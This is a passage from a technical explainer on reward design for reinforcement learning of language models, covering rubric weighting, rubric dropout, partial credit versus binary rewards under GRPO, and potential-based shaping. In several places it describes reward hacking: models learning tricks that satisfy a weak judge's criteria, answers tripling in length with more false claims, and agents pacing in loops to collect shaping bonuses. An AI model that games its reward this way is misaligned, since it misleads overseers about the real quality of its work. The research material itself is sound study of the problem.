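The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the share of criteria met for things to contain rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to the total score. The share met for things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by about 0.2 points. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion about things to avoid, it would have lost only 4.4 points. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims.

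The ratings without a rubric also depend on their instructions. The frontier models had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline, since they didn't train with different weights.

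### What researchers changed

Using the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But quality still fell, and a strong judge is expensive to run on every answer.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a weak judge and randomly removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each update. The judge scored all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards were still comparable. The researchers wanted to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies the same criterion every time, such as a standard set of headings.

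A stronger judge scored answers to separate questions to track quality. When Qwen3-8B trained on the full medical rubrics, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak. Removing about half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points but barely changed the peak.

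Randomly removing criteria doesn't change what the rubric favours on average. Yang and colleagues show that it only scales the expected advantage (before GRPO divides by the spread) and adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. It may therefore slow the learning of tricks, but it can't correct weights that favour the wrong answer.

They also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. It did slightly worse than the unchanged rubric, 27.0% against 28.2%. In VeRPO, by contrast, extra weight on hard tests helped. The two methods use different weighting rules, and they also apply them to different kinds of scores. A unit test applies the same check every time, but a weak judge may score inconsistently on exactly the criteria that a model is learning to game, and extra weight on those criteria would make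 the problem worse.

The closest counterpart to VeRPO is *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, by Xia, Xu and Shi (2026). They sorted the criteria for chat answers into five areas, including factual reliability and communication style, and found that areas with more criteria dominated the reward. Conciseness scores fell steadily as the total score rose.

Their method scores answers within each area separately, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the spread, then averages the results with equal weight. With Qwen3-4B, this raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat answers, and from 40.7 to 49.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The gain was smaller on medical questions, where the original rubrics were better balanced. The model trained with the unchanged rubric still ended above its starting score of 61.8 on Arena-Hard,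 so in this case the late decline reversed only part of the improvement.

Averaging the five areas' scores with equal weight got 64.8, worse than the unchanged rubric. Scores vary more in some areas than in others. If answers score either 0 or 1 for style but between 0.6 and 0.8 for facts, style can move the average five times as much as facts can. Dividing each area's scores by their spread removes this difference, but it can magnify trivial differences within an area.

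Balancing the areas can't make up for criteria that the rubric leaves out. Xia and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's overall preferences, used without a rubric, reached 77.1 on Arena-Hard. Combining it with the balanced rubric, after removing the part of its score that the rubric already explained, raised this to 79.6. This suggests that missing criteria do more harm than badly balanced ones, although the comparison favours the preference model because Arena-Hard also measures overall preference.

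Other methods change how criteria combine. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts a criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on. For example, an explanation of a diagnosis need not earn full credit when the diagnosis is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the whole reward to 0 if an answer fails one of them or only partly meets two. In the heart attack example, the answer that never mentions an ambulance would earn 0 instead of 0.64. But if every answer in a group leaves out the ambulance, they all earn 0, and the model again gets no signal to learn from.

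## Training that settles on the partial result although the full one pays more

Training can teach a model to produce the weaker outcome even when the reward ranks every outcome correctly. This happened when the date-function model settled on programs that passed eight tests. A simple formula shows how an output's reward and how often the model produces it combine to cause this.

### Probability times advantage

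We can picture a language model as giving every possible output a score and converting the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. (Real models score one token at a time.) Suppose training can change each output's score separately. A policy gradient method, averaged over many samples, then changes each score at a rate we can call the output's pull:

pull = probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

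The part in brackets is the output's advantage, before any division by the spread of rewards. The table shows the pulls for three outputs whose average reward is −0.818.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | 1.818 | 0.0018 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.618 | 0.1618 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.899 | −0.182 | −0.1636 |

The best output has a slightly larger advantage, but the model writes the mediocre one 100 times as often. The mediocre output's score therefore grows about 89 times as fast.

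Under these equations, the mediocre output soon takes nearly all the probability. The best output's probability rises a little at first, while the bad output declines, but then falls to about one in 100,000. By then the average reward is almost exactly 0.8, so the mediocre output's advantage is close to zero and the best output's is only 0.2. The pull toward the best output is about a thousand times weaker than at the start. The best output eventually takes over, but only after more than a thousand times as long as it would have needed if the mediocre output had also earned −1. The average reward would climb from −0.82 to 0.80 and then level off, so the run would look finished.

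Mei and colleagues identified this effect in 2020. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls it a gravity well and notes that the best action can become less likely during training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after t updates, the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most 5 ÷ (t × c²), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. If c drops by a factor of 100, guaranteeing the same maximum shortfall takes 10,000 times as many updates.

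### When the model gets stuck

The earlier work showed that a model takes a long time to leave a mediocre output once it writes almost nothing else. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that training can bring the model to that point in the first place. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- There is one prompt and a finite set of outputs, consisting of one best output, one mediocre output and some bad ones.
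- Changing one output's score has no direct effect on the others.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps.
- The mediocre output earns more than the model's initial average reward but less than the best output, and the bad outputs earn less than that average.

Training on the true reward can take longer to get close to the maximum true reward than training on a deliberately wrong reward that scores the mediocre output lowest. For any length of time T, the difference is at least T if the best output starts with a low enough probability.

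The proof first shows that the mediocre output's score grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output loses probability, even though its own score is rising. This continues until the mediocre output is almost certain. The gradient then nearly vanishes, because the mediocre output has almost no advantage and every other output has almost no probability. The less likely the best output was at the start, the closer the mediocre output comes to certainty and the longer the model takes to move away from it. Under the wrong reward, only the best output has an above-average reward, so its probability rises from the start.

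If p is the best output's starting probability, the time needed is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most proportional to 1/p under the wrong one. As p shrinks, the difference between these times grows without limit, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Making the best output a thousand times rarer multiplies that ratio by only about 1.7. The guarantee is probably loose, since the ratio in the three-output example above is far larger.

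The theorem also assumes a rather extreme starting point. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it requires the bad outputs to have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output to have a probability below about one in a million. The mediocre output must therefore start above 90%, which excludes the example in the table. But Shang and colleagues ran simulations in which the mediocre output started at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The model still concentrated on the mediocre output first, and it stayed there longer when the best output started rarer. They found the same pattern when they estimated the gradient from samples.

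The pull formula also shows when partial credit does little harm. An output that earns less than the current average has a negative pull, so a wrong reward below that average usually doesn't draw the model toward that output. A wrong reward also has little effect if the model hardly ever writes the output, although Shang and colleagues' guarantee for this case weakens exponentially with the length of training.

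A large variance in rewards at the start of training can be misleading. In the three-output example, the initial variance is about 0.29 when the mediocre output earns 0.8, and 0.004 when it earns −1. Partial credit thus appears to give a much richer signal, and it produces faster progress at first, but the variance collapses once the model writes almost nothing but the mediocre output.

Changing the update rule may also help. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) adjust each update according to the output's advantage and how unlikely it was, so that surprising successes count for more. For small problems, they prove that an idealised version of this rule escapes a mediocre action much faster. The proof doesn't extend to networks whose outputs share parameters, where they found a counterexample. Such a network did recover faster from bad starting points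 in a test on handwritten digits, however.

### Partial solutions that resemble full ones

The assumption that outputs have independent scores is unrealistic for a language model. Making one program more likely also changes the probability of programs like it. Shang and colleagues represent each output by a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and measure similarity by the inner product of two vectors. Leaving out the bad outputs, the best output's score changes at a rate of

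(pull of best × squared length of its vector) + (pull of mediocre × similarity of the two).

Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their similarity is 0.5. At the starting point in the table, the best output contributes 0.0018 to its own score and the mediocre output contributes 0.081. Nearly all of the increase in the best output's score therefore comes from partial credit. If the similarity is −0.5, the mediocre output lowers the best output's score by 0.081 instead.

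Shang and colleagues prove that with negative similarity, the delay is longer, and from some starting points the model never gets past the mediocre reward. They also prove that with positive similarity, under some further conditions on the vectors, the mediocre output causes no such delay. If the two outputs are similar enough, partial credit can even be necessary for the best output to become more likely than the mediocre one. Without it, the mediocre output has a negative pull that also holds back the best output.

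Rewarding a partial program helps when an update that favours it also favours the complete program. Similarity between their code is an imperfect test of this. In the date task, the program that leaves out leading zeros shares nearly all its code with the complete program, so rewarding that program should help, whereas the shortcut that returns its input unchanged shares almost none. The earlier experiments with failed Python programs tested the effect of updates directly, and the updates often pushed in opposite directions.

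Similarity to a mediocre output also stops helping once the average reward exceeds what that output earns. Training then makes the mediocre output less likely, which holds back the outputs that resemble it.

### Two writing constraints

To test the theory on real language models, Shang and colleagues added two writing constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

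In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The first constraint is far easier to satisfy by chance. The model learned only this easier constraint with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward. When the model satisfied the two constraints about equally often at the start of training, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved similarly on other pairs of constraints.

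In the uneven case, though, the binary reward taught Qwen both constraints in only about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither. A designer who has no use for a response that satisfies only one constraint should still prefer the binary reward, but one who values such a response at more than half of a complete one might reasonably choose partial credit.

The training setup also helped the binary reward. Each update used 16 prompts with 96 attempts each, or 1,536 attempts in total, so even an output with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once every seven updates. With 16 attempts per prompt, it would appear about once every 39 updates.

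Partial credit worked on some other uneven pairs of constraints. In one, the response had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. Partial credit taught the model both constraints quickly, while the binary reward failed. In another, the response had to include every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list, and both rewards worked. The starting probabilities therefore don't determine which reward is better.

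One possible reason is that the model receives 0.5 for each constraint it satisfies, even if it satisfies only the hard one. The multiples of 7 between 10 and 50 are always the same six numbers, so a model that happens to print them once can learn to repeat them. Following the alphabet word by word requires a different response to every prompt, and the model loses the credit if it makes a single mistake.

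These experiments show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common each one is. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative. Training also stopped after 1,000 updates, so a model that had learned only one constraint might have learned the other later.

### Judging a reward by the errors that matter

The same theory suggests a different way to evaluate reward models, which learn to score answers from people's preferences. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy ignores a mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the average for the language model's answers, since training won't push the model towards that answer.

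They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a substitute for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, training with a reward model whose harm-aware accuracy was 0.850 lowered the true reward by 1.95, while training with one at 0.864 raised it by 0.40.

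### Why GRPO makes a small credit large

A designer worried about partial credit may keep it small, for example 0.2 for a program that runs without errors. This has little effect under GRPO because GRPO divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards.

Suppose one output in a group of N earns a credit of c and the rest earn 0. The mean is c ÷ N, and the standard deviation is c√(N − 1) ÷ N. The output's advantage is therefore

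(c − c ÷ N) ÷ (c√(N − 1) ÷ N) = √(N − 1).

If one output in a group of 16 earns credit c and the rest earn nothing, c cancels out of the advantage. The output's advantage is √15, or about 3.87, whether it earned 0.2 or 1. GRPO's tiny constant changes this only if the credit is itself tiny. Otherwise, the size of the credit affects the advantage only when better outputs appear in the group.

| Rewards in a group of 16 | Advantage of an output scoring 0.2 | Advantage of an output scoring 1 |
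|---|---|---|
| One 0.2, fifteen 0 | 3.87 | – |
| One 1, fifteen 0 | – | 3.87 |
| One 1, one 0.2, fourteen 0 | 0.51 | 3.80 |
| One 1, twelve 0.2, three 0 | −0.06 | 3.62 |

If the model succeeds fully once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups contain a full success. In the other groups, when one attempt earns a partial credit of 0.2 and the rest earn nothing, GRPO gives that attempt the same advantage it would give a lone full success. This is why the credit for running Lua code in *Agnostics* could have a large effect even though it was only a fifth of the full reward.

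The division also helps the full solution once the model has settled on the partial one. If fifteen outputs earn 0.8 and one earns 1, the better output again gets an advantage of 3.87, however small the difference in reward. The exact-gradient theory doesn't include this boost, so it may overstate how long GRPO would stay stuck. But the model still has to write the better output first. If each output has a one in 100,000 chance of being the better one, only about one in 6,250 groups of 16 would contain it.

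*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The better output gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 1.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the main mathematical difference between these methods. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for binary rewards, this omission shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of 8 and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Advantages from small credits shrink more. In a group of 16, the advantage of a lone full success shrinks by a factor of about 4, and that of a lone 0.2 credit by about 21.

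Without GRPO's division, the size of the credit matters again. Suppose a model writes a full solution once in a thousand attempts and a partial one three times in ten, and all other outputs earn 0. A credit of 0.2 then gives the partial solution about 44 times the pull of the full one. Lowering the credit to 0.006 makes the two pulls about equal, but such a small credit would do very little to guide the model. With the division, lowering the credit has almost no effect in the many groups that contain no full solution.

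In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Reddit users who had asked for recommendations. In one version, the reward for a suggested title was the share of people replying to the request who had also named it. If 40 people replied and one list in a group contained a title that only one of them had named, that list got the same advantage as if all 40 had named the title.

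With this reward, training diverged on Llama-3.2-3B after about 850 steps. But when Li and colleagues also controlled the length of the lists, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters trained normally and did about as well as it did with a reward of 1 for any title that someone had named. They therefore treat the equal advantages as a worst case. Dividing by each group's spread improved that model's results with both rewards, so removing the division doesn't always help.

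### When partial credit speeds learning

Partial credit has the clearest advantage when the model almost never fully succeeds. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared binary and graded rewards for medical answers. Only 21 of 6,000 answers earned the binary reward, and even answers that met about 90% of the rubric got 0. At that rate, only about 2% of groups of six answers would contain a success. The graded reward gave credit to 62.2% of answers.

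That paper credits the graded rewards with steady improvement, but the number of perfect answers was 21 or 22 under every reward except one that added a bonus for complex prompts. By that count, the extra signal didn't make perfect answers more common.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) show where partial credit helps and where it stops helping. They wrote puzzles in a programming language they designed, based on a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. They then tried three training schemes.

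- **Binary reward only.** The model made no progress, since it had no successes to learn from.
- **Pass rate only.** The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and it passed every test on fewer than 0.01% of attempts.
- **Pass rate, then binary.** After a warm-up on the pass rate, the full success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps under the binary reward. It then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

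Training on the pass rate made the model just good enough to succeed fully on occasion, but couldn't improve it further. Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts per step, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce about one complete program every 13 steps. That program competes with hundreds of partial solutions that also earn reward under the pass rate. With the binary reward, only complete programs earn anything, so each success can make the next one more likely.

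The same two-stage approach made almost no difference when researchers compared pass rates with binary rewards on ordinary Python problems. Those models could already solve many of the problems, so they didn't need help to reach their first success.

Partial credit can also help when partial and full solutions share most of their content. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) builds this condition into the reward. A failed attempt earns credit according to how closely its code resembles that of the successful attempts in its group, up to a fixed maximum. If no attempt in the group succeeds, none earns partial credit. A small credit therefore can't receive the advantage of a full success, because the group always contains a full success too. But the scheme provides no signal on problems the model never solves, and code that looks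 similar may still take the wrong approach.

Sometimes the choice between a binary reward and partial credit hardly matters. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools when answering questions. One version earned a reward only for an exactly correct answer, and the other earned partial credit for sharing words with the correct answer. With everything else the same, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0% with the binary reward and 48.2% with partial credit. The method used PPO, so it didn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group, as GRPO does. A model that gets nearly half its answers exactly right also has plenty of successes to learn from.

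### Where the crossover lies

No experiment published through 2026 appears to have varied the starting success rate step by step while keeping the task and the model fixed. The existing results come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how rare full success must be before partial credit becomes the better choice.

| Setting | Full success at the start | Binary reward | Partial credit |
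|---|---|---|---|
| Robot puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | None in 128 attempts per puzzle | Failed | Levelled off alone, but worked as a warm-up |
| Fortran problems in *Agnostics* | 0.09% of attempts | Worked | Not tested in Fortran |
| Verb and alphabet constraints (Shang and colleagues) | Low | Worked in about half of runs | Learned one constraint |
| Verb and multiples of 7 (Shang and colleagues) | Near zero | Failed | Learned both |

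The Fortran result shows that a low success rate alone doesn't rule out a binary reward. The number of attempts matters too. At a success rate of 0.09%, a run with 1,536 attempts per update would produce more than one full success per update on average, while a run with 64 attempts would produce one about every 17 updates. Any crossover therefore probably depends on the expected number of successes during training and on how much the partial solutions help the model find full ones.

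The last two rows also show why a single threshold may not exist. Both tasks required a verb at the start and something else the model rarely did, yet with partial credit the model learned both constraints in one task and only the easier one in the other. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that change with the prompt and the stage of training, so that partial credit is available while the model needs it and removed once full successes are common enough.

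## Paying for progress without changing which behaviour is best

A designer can pay an agent for progress without changing which behaviour is best, provided the agent also loses reward for giving up ground. Potential-based shaping works this way. The designer gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ, which is higher in states that look closer to the goal. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

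bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other potential between the first and the last. The sum therefore collapses to

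total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the last state has a potential of 0, or if the episode never ends and γᵀ approaches 0, the progress rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. All policies start from the same state, so this changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

A closed loop ends where it began, so without discounting its bonuses add up to 0. With discounting, the bonuses from a loop of k steps starting at state s total −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s), which is a small loss if the potential is positive. But the agent still has to give back Φ(s) later in the episode, and the loop delays that by k steps, which exactly offsets the loss.

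A corridor of five cells, A to E, shows this in numbers. The agent starts in A and can step left or right. Reaching E, the exit, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The first step's reward counts in full, and γ is 0.9. The potentials of A to E are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.

Stepping from A to B earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.16. The next two steps right earn 0.14 and 0.12. The last step earns the exit reward of 1 minus D's potential of 0.8, or 0.2. Stepping back from B to A brings a penalty of 0.22, which is larger than the reward for stepping from A to B. The table compares three routes, and its last column shows a cruder scheme that gives 0.3 for every step right and no penalty for steps left.

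| Route | Exit reward only | With potential-based bonus | With 0.3 per step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.76 |
| To B, back to A, then to the exit | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| To D, then between C and D for ever | 0 | −0.20 | 1.85 |

The potential-based bonus lowers every return by 0.2, the potential of the starting cell, so it doesn't change which route is best. The cruder scheme makes it best to pace back and forth forever, just as it made riding in circles best for the bicycle.

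### What the theorem says in each direction

According to the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. Klassen adds that the bonus lowers every policy's value in a state by that state's potential, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Conversely, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe if the designer knows nothing about the environment. For any bonus without this form, there is some environment and some ordinary reward for which the bonus changes the optimal policy. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, points out that this half of the proof needs an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

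Even given the converse, a bonus of another form can be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, the direct route still gives the highest return with a bonus of 0.2 per step right, and pacing overtakes it only when the bonus exceeds about 0.27. But the designer had to calculate the returns for this corridor to know that, whereas a potential-based bonus is safe without the calculation.

### Which changes keep the whole ranking

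For a fixed environment, three kinds of change to a reward keep the whole ranking of policies, separately or together:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding a potential-based bonus
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 in both, so replacing one with the other doesn't change which policy is best. This equivalence depends on the probabilities, so the replacement may change how policies rank in a new environment.

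Partial credit that goes beyond these three changes reverses some comparison or turns it into a tie, and by Skalse and colleagues' theorem it is hackable over all stochastic policies.

If a designer cares only about which behaviour is best, more changes to the reward are allowed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by identifying all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. Some of them reorder everything below the best behaviour. For example, a reward of 1 for a complete date function, 0.5 for a program that passes two tests and 0.1 for one that passes nine still makes the complete program optimal. But if training never finds the complete program, it will favour the two-test program over the nine-test one.

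### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, so it can't be used to choose a helpful one. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. In the corridor, those values are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells A to D. With these potentials, every step right earns exactly 0, including the last, and every step left loses between 0.15 and 0.19. The agent can then act optimally by comparing only immediate rewards.

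A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining steps. In another, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number collected.

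Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization*, showed that a shaped agent learns exactly as an unshaped agent does if both have the same experiences and the unshaped agent starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The result covers agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action. For these agents, potential-based shaping supplies a starting guess, which is where Sutton and Barto suggested putting the designer's hints. Training gradually overwrites a bad guess, but it does not fix a badly chosen ordinary reward.

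### The potential must be zero when the episode ends

The total bonus is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so it depends on how the episode ends unless the final state's potential is 0. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that a non-zero final potential can change the optimal policy.

Suppose the language model writing the date function has a program that passes eight of ten tests. Only a program that passes all ten earns the true reward of 1. The potential is the pass rate, there is no discounting, and the episode ends when the model submits. The model can submit now or attempt a rewrite that has a 30% chance of passing every test and otherwise passes none. The table gives the expected reward from this point on.

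| Choice | True reward only | Final potential kept | Final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit now | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Rewrite, then submit | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

If the model keeps the final potential, submitting the incomplete program is optimal, although that program can never earn the true reward. With a final potential of 0, the rewrite scores 0.3 higher than submitting, just as it does without shaping, because the model loses the 0.8 it received for partial progress whichever option it chooses.

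The same condition applies when an episode ends because time runs out. *Reward Shaping* proves the theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps and includes a final term that subtracts the potential of whatever state the agent is in. (If every episode ends in the same state, a fixed potential there does no harm without discounting, because it adds the same amount to every return.)

### Potentials that change or depend on the past

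The cancellation also requires the agent to lose the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Suppose a designer lowers the potential of cell C from 0.6 to 0.4 while the agent is there. Without discounting, the agent gained 0.6 on arriving and loses only 0.4 on leaving, so it keeps 0.2. If the potential returns to 0.6 before the next visit and drops to 0.4 again during it, the agent can gain another 0.2.

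Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to let potentials vary with time. The bonus subtracts the potential the old state had when the agent arrived there, not the one it has when the agent leaves. The intermediate potentials then cancel in the sum, as before.

Credit that depends on the past needs a different fix. In the flag task, a cell's potential depends on how many flags the agent has already collected, so the 1999 experiment included the flag count in the state. Each combination of cell and count then had its own potential.

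Another method, dynamic potential-based advice, tries to convert arbitrary advice, such as "go left when the pole leans left", into a potential that the agent learns during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) showed, in theory and in experiments, that this method is flawed. The paper proposes a replacement that keeps the advice out of the reward and uses it to influence the agent's choice of actions directly, with a weight that falls to 0 during training.

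### Bonuses on the way into a forbidden state

Even when the potential satisfies every condition, a worse action can earn a larger immediate bonus than a better one. Suppose the corridor has a pit beside cell A, and falling into it ends the episode with no reward. The designer sets each cell's potential to minus the number of steps to the exit, so cells A to D have potentials of −4, −3, −2 and −1. The exit and the pit both have a potential of 0, as the theorem requires. Without discounting, falling from A into the pit earns a bonus of 0 − (−4) = 4, while stepping from A towards the exit earns −3 − (−4) = 1.

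Over a whole episode, the pit earns 4 and the exit earns 5, so the exit is still better by 1. But an agent that hasn't learned what follows the first step will prefer the pit. Adding 5 to each non-terminal potential makes the fall earn −1, but then the last step through the exit earns −3, even with the exit reward included. In both versions the exit has the higher total, but a short-sighted agent can choose wrongly.

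This problem affects reward machines, which are lists of task stages with rules for moving between them. When an event such as "coffee collected" occurs, the machine moves to the next stage and issues the reward. Because the machine records what the agent has already done, researchers can attach potentials to its stages. Some machines also have a stage for violations, such as hitting an obstacle.

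In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) compared three shaped reward-machine methods with their own scheme. They report that the shaped methods couldn't distinguish good endings from bad ones, because completing a subgoal and hitting an obstacle had the same potential. The shaped methods failed to learn effectively in tasks where a subgoal was impossible, such as delivering coffee to a blocked office.

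That failure partly follows from the guarantee. If no policy can finish the task, the binary reward is 0 for all of them, and potential-based shaping leaves them tied. The evaluation, however, gave a point for each completed subgoal, and the shaping provided no lasting incentive to complete subgoals.

Kwon and colleagues also gave the three methods an ordinary reward of 1 for each intermediate stage. Performance fell for all three in both simulated worlds they tested. They suggest that shaping was already rewarding some moves into violation stages and that the extra reward made this worse, but they didn't test that explanation directly. The whole task was possible in both worlds, so the experiment didn't cover impossible tasks, where such a reward could have helped most.

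Their own reward gives credit for each reduction in a stage's distance from completion. It doesn't have the potential-based form, so it can change which behaviour is best, as their worked example shows. A robot must collect a blue flag and an orange flag while avoiding a yellow one, with a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9. Collecting only the blue flag, after 10 steps, earns 0.39. Collecting both, after 16 and 20 steps, earns 0.34, so the incomplete result scores higher because it comes sooner. When they added a penalty for remaining in the same stage, the highest-scoring of the three policies they compared was to walk straight into the yellow flag.

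With a reward of 1 for finishing and a true potential, the robot that collects one flag would earn 0 and the robot that collects both would earn about 0.14. Kwon and colleagues instead raise the reward for stages the agent has not yet reached whenever its success rate stays low. After one such update in the example, collecting both flags earns 13.85. They prove that enough updates, if large enough, make the best achievable progress optimal. Their method generally learned faster than the shaped methods, but two of them did better in an office task with unreliable movement. Their agent probably got stuck fetching coffee from a nearby machine in that task, which made the rest of its route longer.

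### Why strict shaping does nothing for GRPO

When GRPO assigns one score to each whole attempt, strict potential-based shaping without discounting has no effect on the advantages. All attempts at a prompt start from the same state, so shaping changes all their scores by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are still 0.

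In the date task, if the model writes its program in one go, partly written code is the only intermediate state to which a designer could attach a pass rate. Even if each token counts as a step, the total bonus is the same for every program.

A designer who wants to rank failed attempts has to let them keep some of the potential at the end, and so loses the 1999 guarantee. Two methods from 2026 do this deliberately and have a weaker proven guarantee.

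### Matching points in a reference solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, break one reference solution for each problem into reasoning points. These are intermediate results, such as a lemma in a proof, that later steps can use without repeating the derivation. The training software splits each attempt into segments, and a judge counts how many of these points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. A segment's reward is the increase in that count.

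Scoring attempts only by how many results they match in a reference solution can favour a worse policy. Suppose the reference has nine intermediate results and a final answer, each worth one point. An attempt that derives all nine intermediate results but gets the final answer wrong earns 9 points, while one that reaches the right answer through a symmetry argument, using none of those results, earns 1. A model trained on this score would learn to follow the reference even when it could solve the problem a better way.

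Fu and colleagues fix this by giving full credit for skipped points. They arrange the points in a graph of their dependencies. A point counts as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. Every point is a prerequisite of the final answer, so reaching the right answer by any route earns credit for all ten.

The segment rewards add up to the final count, which can't exceed the number of points, n. A policy averages n only if it reaches the right answer with certainty. If at least one such policy exists, the optimal policies are the same as under a binary reward.

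For problems without exact checks, the judge is a Gemini model, and its prompt affects how well it counts. To choose a prompt, Fu and colleagues gave the trained model increasingly long openings of the reference solution and compared its success rate with the judge's count, since the two should rise together. The rank correlation between them was 0.856 with the chosen prompt and 0.768 with a standard rubric prompt.

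They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic maths problems of three lengths, measured in steps from the given facts to the answer. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Binary | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Matched points, one total per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Matched points, credited by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

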